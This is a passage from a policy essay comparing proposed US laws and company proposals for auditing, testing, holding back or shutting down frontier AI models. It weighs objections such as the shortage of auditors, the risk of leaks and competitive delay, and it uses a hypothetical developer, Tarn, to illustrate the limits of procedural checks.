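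The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to prior approval. Under it, a compulsory Department of Energy programme would test the most powerful models before they reach the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

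OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a requirement would apply earlier than any rule about releases, so it could also cover models that a developer never releases.

| Proposal | What the check judges | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Procedure | Nobody directly, though a court could order compliance |
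| FRONTIER Act, verification every six months | Adequacy | Nobody, unless the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk and refers it |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Danger of the model | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and the danger of its models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has happened | The Department of Homeland Security |
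| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The model, through government tests | Developers must submit to testing before marketing |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | Nothing until a review process exists | The law itself |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | The argument that a training run is safe | Whoever has the right to reject the case |

Only the FRONTIER Act's annual audit is mainly a check on procedure, and no release depends on its result. The powers to stop a model are all triggered by danger or harm.

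### Objections and replies

Critics of a mandatory hold worry that there are too few competent auditors. The shortage is a serious problem for judging adequacy. California has yet to credential anyone, and Virginia has only begun to study licensing. It is much less serious for checking a short list of procedural controls. If five developers each released 12 updates a year, and two reviewers spent three days on each, the work would take 360 working days, less than two full-time reviewers work in a year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and tries to attract them by shielding them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct.

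Developers also fear leaks. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to the auditing and data-sharing duties in a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The bill lets developers keep auditors on site and restrict their note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. Neither precaution removes the risk, but a reviewer can confirm 14 days of testing from access logs, without seeing the model's weights or how the company trained it.

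The objection that delay helps careless rivals is strong against a voluntary hold. If Tarn waits 14 days and its competitor doesn't, the competitor gains two weeks. A law that makes everyone wait leaves their order unchanged. The Cato Institute raises a similar problem with the White House accord, which does not bind new companies that haven't signed it. The FRONTIER Act would cover any sufficiently large developer doing business in the United States, but an American regulator would struggle to hold back a foreign company that published its model's weights abroad. That is a reason to keep holds short and limit them to steps that could change the decision.

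A fourth problem, which a hold would make worse, is that people will read "cleared for release" as "safe". Cato asks whether a positive audit under the accord would mean the government won't take the developer to court. A law can settle this explicitly, as California's does by making an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. The attestation could also state only the facts: "Outside testers had access for 14 days. The signer did not assess the model." Marketing departments will shorten this, but a regulator could treat a misleading summary as a false statement.

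The hardest objection to answer is that developers will promise less once their promises bind. The more serious the consequences of a failed check, the more reason Tarn has to replace "14 days" with "appropriate testing". A notice period would reveal that change, but only a minimum standard can forbid it, and the regulator must then judge how much testing is adequate.

### Where a check on procedure stops being enough

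Even if Tarn accepts everything above, the model that can coach beginners through failed experiments would still reach the public, because Tarn's exam never tested that ability. Outside testers may also miss it if they only attack the filters. Every control would then pass, and the hold would end on time.

A procedural hold works when the rule already describes the right precaution and the danger is that somebody will skip it. Someone has to judge whether the precaution is adequate when a developer writes or weakens a threshold, when a model can do things that the tests never covered, and when the rule is vague. A procedural check can help identify these cases. For example, Tarn's hold could require an outside expert to review the exam whenever a model gained a new kind of input, such as photographs. A reviewer could confirm that the expert had reviewed the exam, but not that the expert was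 right.

OpenAI's safety-case proposal needs both kinds of check. A procedural reviewer could confirm that the case existed before the training run continued and that the right people had signed it. But Tarn could pass that review with a well-presented argument based on its flawed exam. The proposal would constrain training only if someone who understood the argument and was independent of the developer could reject it.

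The FRONTIER Act provides for that judgement but does little if it is unfavourable. If a verifier found Tarn's exam inadequate, Tarn would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommended fixes. The verifier's opinion on whether that was enough would then go to the Under Secretary. The bill gives nobody a clear power to hold the model back in the meantime unless a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have tools to make companies close gaps early.

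The bill leaves some room for this because it instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Such a rule could bar a developer from releasing its next model until the verifier accepts its fixes. That hold would depend on whether the fixes were adequate, and it would stop Tarn where the procedural hold did not. But it would also give a private verifier, whom Tarn chose and pays, something close to a veto over the release, so Tarn would have far more reason to look for a lenient verifier.
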